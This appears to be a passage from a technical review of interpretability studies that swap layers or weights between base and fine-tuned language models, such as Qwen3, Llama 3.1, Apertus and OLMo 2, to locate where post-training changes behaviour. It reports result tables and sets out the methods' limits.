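Released models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show why one depends more on its earlier layers than another. Zhou therefore fine-tuned two versions of each of two base models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the same problems, answers, number of training steps and other settings. Every problem appeared in four output formats: plain text, JSON, XML and a reversed answer. Zhou requested the format with an ordinary instruction in the *familiar* version and with an invented code such as ::DAX:: in the *novel* version.

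Zhou trained each version on 1,928 examples and repeated the training with three random seeds. All the models learned the task, producing the requested format in at least 99.8 percent of held-out cases. The table shows, in logits, how much larger the interaction was with invented codes than with familiar instructions.

| Base model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Pooled (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
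| Qwen3 4B | +3.05 | +9.50 | +4.13 | +5.56 (3.07 to 9.47) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.09 | +3.72 | +6.73 | +4.18 (2.11 to 6.70) |

The result makes sense if the base model's earlier layers already process a request for JSON in a useful way, so that fine-tuning can change how the late layers respond to it. An invented code has no learned meaning in the base model, so training has to build the connection, and these results suggest that it builds much of it in the layers before the cut.

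The sizes are uncertain because they vary between seeds. The margin also depends on a comparison token. When Zhou scored only the correct token's logit, the shift fell to 2.15 for Qwen but was almost unchanged for Llama, at 4.13. In two of the three Llama runs with invented codes, the interaction was negative, meaning that the late layers' change still worked better on the base model's state. The experiment therefore shows that a new kind of request increases dependence on earlier computation, though that dependence can still be negative.

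It also shows why we cannot use matching outputs to locate a change. Two models trained from the same base can both learn the same answers almost perfectly, but with different contributions from the earlier and late layers.

### Which token wins, and by how much

The first version of the cross-patching study also examined whether middle and late layers have different functions. Zhou substituted a middle or late window from one model into the other and counted how often the recipient switched to the donor's token.

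| Substitution | Middle window | Late window |
|---|---|---|
| Chat into base | 25.6% | 18.8% |
| Base into chat | 28.2% | 21.5% |

Middle layers transferred the identity of the winning token somewhat more often, while late layers had more effect on its margin. Inside the chat model, the late feed-forward blocks added 0.99 logits of support for the chat model's token, compared with 0.14 from the middle blocks and −0.09 from the early ones. But the chat model's late feed-forward updates increased the margin by only 0.004 logits when applied to the base model's state. This agrees with the audit, in which late chat blocks had little reliable effect on the base model.

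In another experiment, Zhou started with a base model in which only the last two or three layers came from the chat model. Adding the chat model's middle feed-forward blocks raised the margin by 1.71 logits. Supplying the chat model's complete state just before those last layers raised it by 5.15, so the middle blocks alone provided a third of that increase.

A lens curve that rises steeply near the end may therefore show late layers increasing the lead of a token that earlier layers had already made a candidate. The evidence for these separate roles is modest, because the two windows differ by about 7 percentage points and each transfers the token in less than a third of cases. Zhou describes the change from middle to late layers as gradual.

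### Changes located before the late layers

Laubrock, working independently of Zhou, joined the lower layers of a base model to the upper layers of its supervised fine-tuned version, and vice versa. In one experiment, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a summary of a German textbook chapter. Laubrock scored them by *sensitivity*, which is zero for guessing and negative if a model tends to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. The table shows the results for Apertus 1.5 8B, an openly documented model with 32 layers.

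| First 8 layers | Remaining 24 layers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | +0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | +0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |

The first eight layers determined the outcome. When these came from the base model, the combined model could still distinguish the texts, although the other three quarters of its layers came from the fine-tuned version. In OLMo 2 7B, the first six fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the whole decline.

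On another task, fine-tuning improved the models. The base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2 often misjudged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", but the fine-tuned versions judged them well. Laubrock traced this improvement mainly to layers 9 to 16. In both tasks, the decisive layers come before the point where Zhou cuts a 32-layer model, so a test that exchanged only the late layers would have missed most of the change.

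Some of the joined models behaved unlike either unmodified model. One scored −0.50 in the table, well below both. Laubrock found no such overshoot in Apertus on a factual task that fine-tuning had hardly changed, but the model's scores there were far from chance and harder to disturb. Laubrock cautions that the exchange shows which weights are enough to transfer a difference to the other model, but doesn't show that those layers compute it.

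In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the difference in the weights of individual attention heads and neurons. A component can seem important in a comparison of activations only because it collects or amplifies the output of earlier components. Copying only its weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model tests whether training stored the change there. For instruction following, Sun and colleagues found candidate sources in shallow layers, components that gather the sources' output in middle layers, and components that carry out the instruction in later layers.

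The sequence fits Zhou's results, but the method partly guarantees it. Sun and colleagues identify a source by whether its weights restore a particular direction at one chosen layer. Components after that layer can't affect the direction there, so they can only count as carrying out the instruction, even if they learned part of the behavior by themselves.

### Limits of the cross-patching evidence

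A combination of two models' layers never occurs in ordinary use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes how an exchange can give the expected output through later computation that doesn't occur in any natural run. It adds that researchers can't directly observe whether this has happened in a real model. The chat model's late layers might work poorly on the base model's state because they lack specific information, or because any unfamiliar state disrupts them.

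Zhou tried several ways to separate these explanations. Rotating one model's states to better align them with the other's left the interaction almost unchanged at 1.61 logits. Moving gradually from the base state to the chat state increased the effect smoothly, with no sudden failure. Random changes of the same size produced 31 percent of the effect. Most of the interaction is therefore specific to the real states, but part of it could be a general reaction to altered input.

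The prompts had no chat template because the two models' states had to line up position by position. Zhou's test therefore leaves out the template's control tokens, where Minder and colleagues found much of the chat-specific information in Gemma 2 2B. As a result, the test may underestimate how much the late layers of a normally formatted chat model rely on earlier computation.

Zhou's figures also come from a selected position, the first where the models disagree. At later disagreements chosen at random, the interaction was 56 percent as large. The interaction almost vanished when Zhou scored the same two tokens at an earlier position, before the models disagreed. The results provide little evidence about the many positions where both models choose the same token.

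The selected tokens affect the final answer somewhat. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, Zhou forced Llama's chat model to continue from either its own token or the base model's where the two models chose different ones. The chat model reached the right answer in 74.9 percent of cases with its own token and 71.7 percent with the base model's.

The cut at 60 percent is a convenience. The interaction was positive at every cut Zhou tried from 40 percent of the depth to the last block, so it doesn't depend on where the cut is made within that range. For the same reason, it can't show which layer the earlier contribution begins at.

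### What to ask when a study locates a change in the late layers

To test a claim that post-training changed a behavior "in the late layers", a study should run the chat model's late layers on the base model's earlier state. A study that runs them only inside the chat model can't distinguish a change like OpenMath2's, which works on either state, from one that depends on earlier computation. Zhou recommends reporting the late layers' effect with each model's earlier state, which requires no new training once the software for exchanging states is in place. The study should also run the base model's late layers on the chat model's state. In Zhou's five pairs, that combination produced half of the difference without any change to the late layers.
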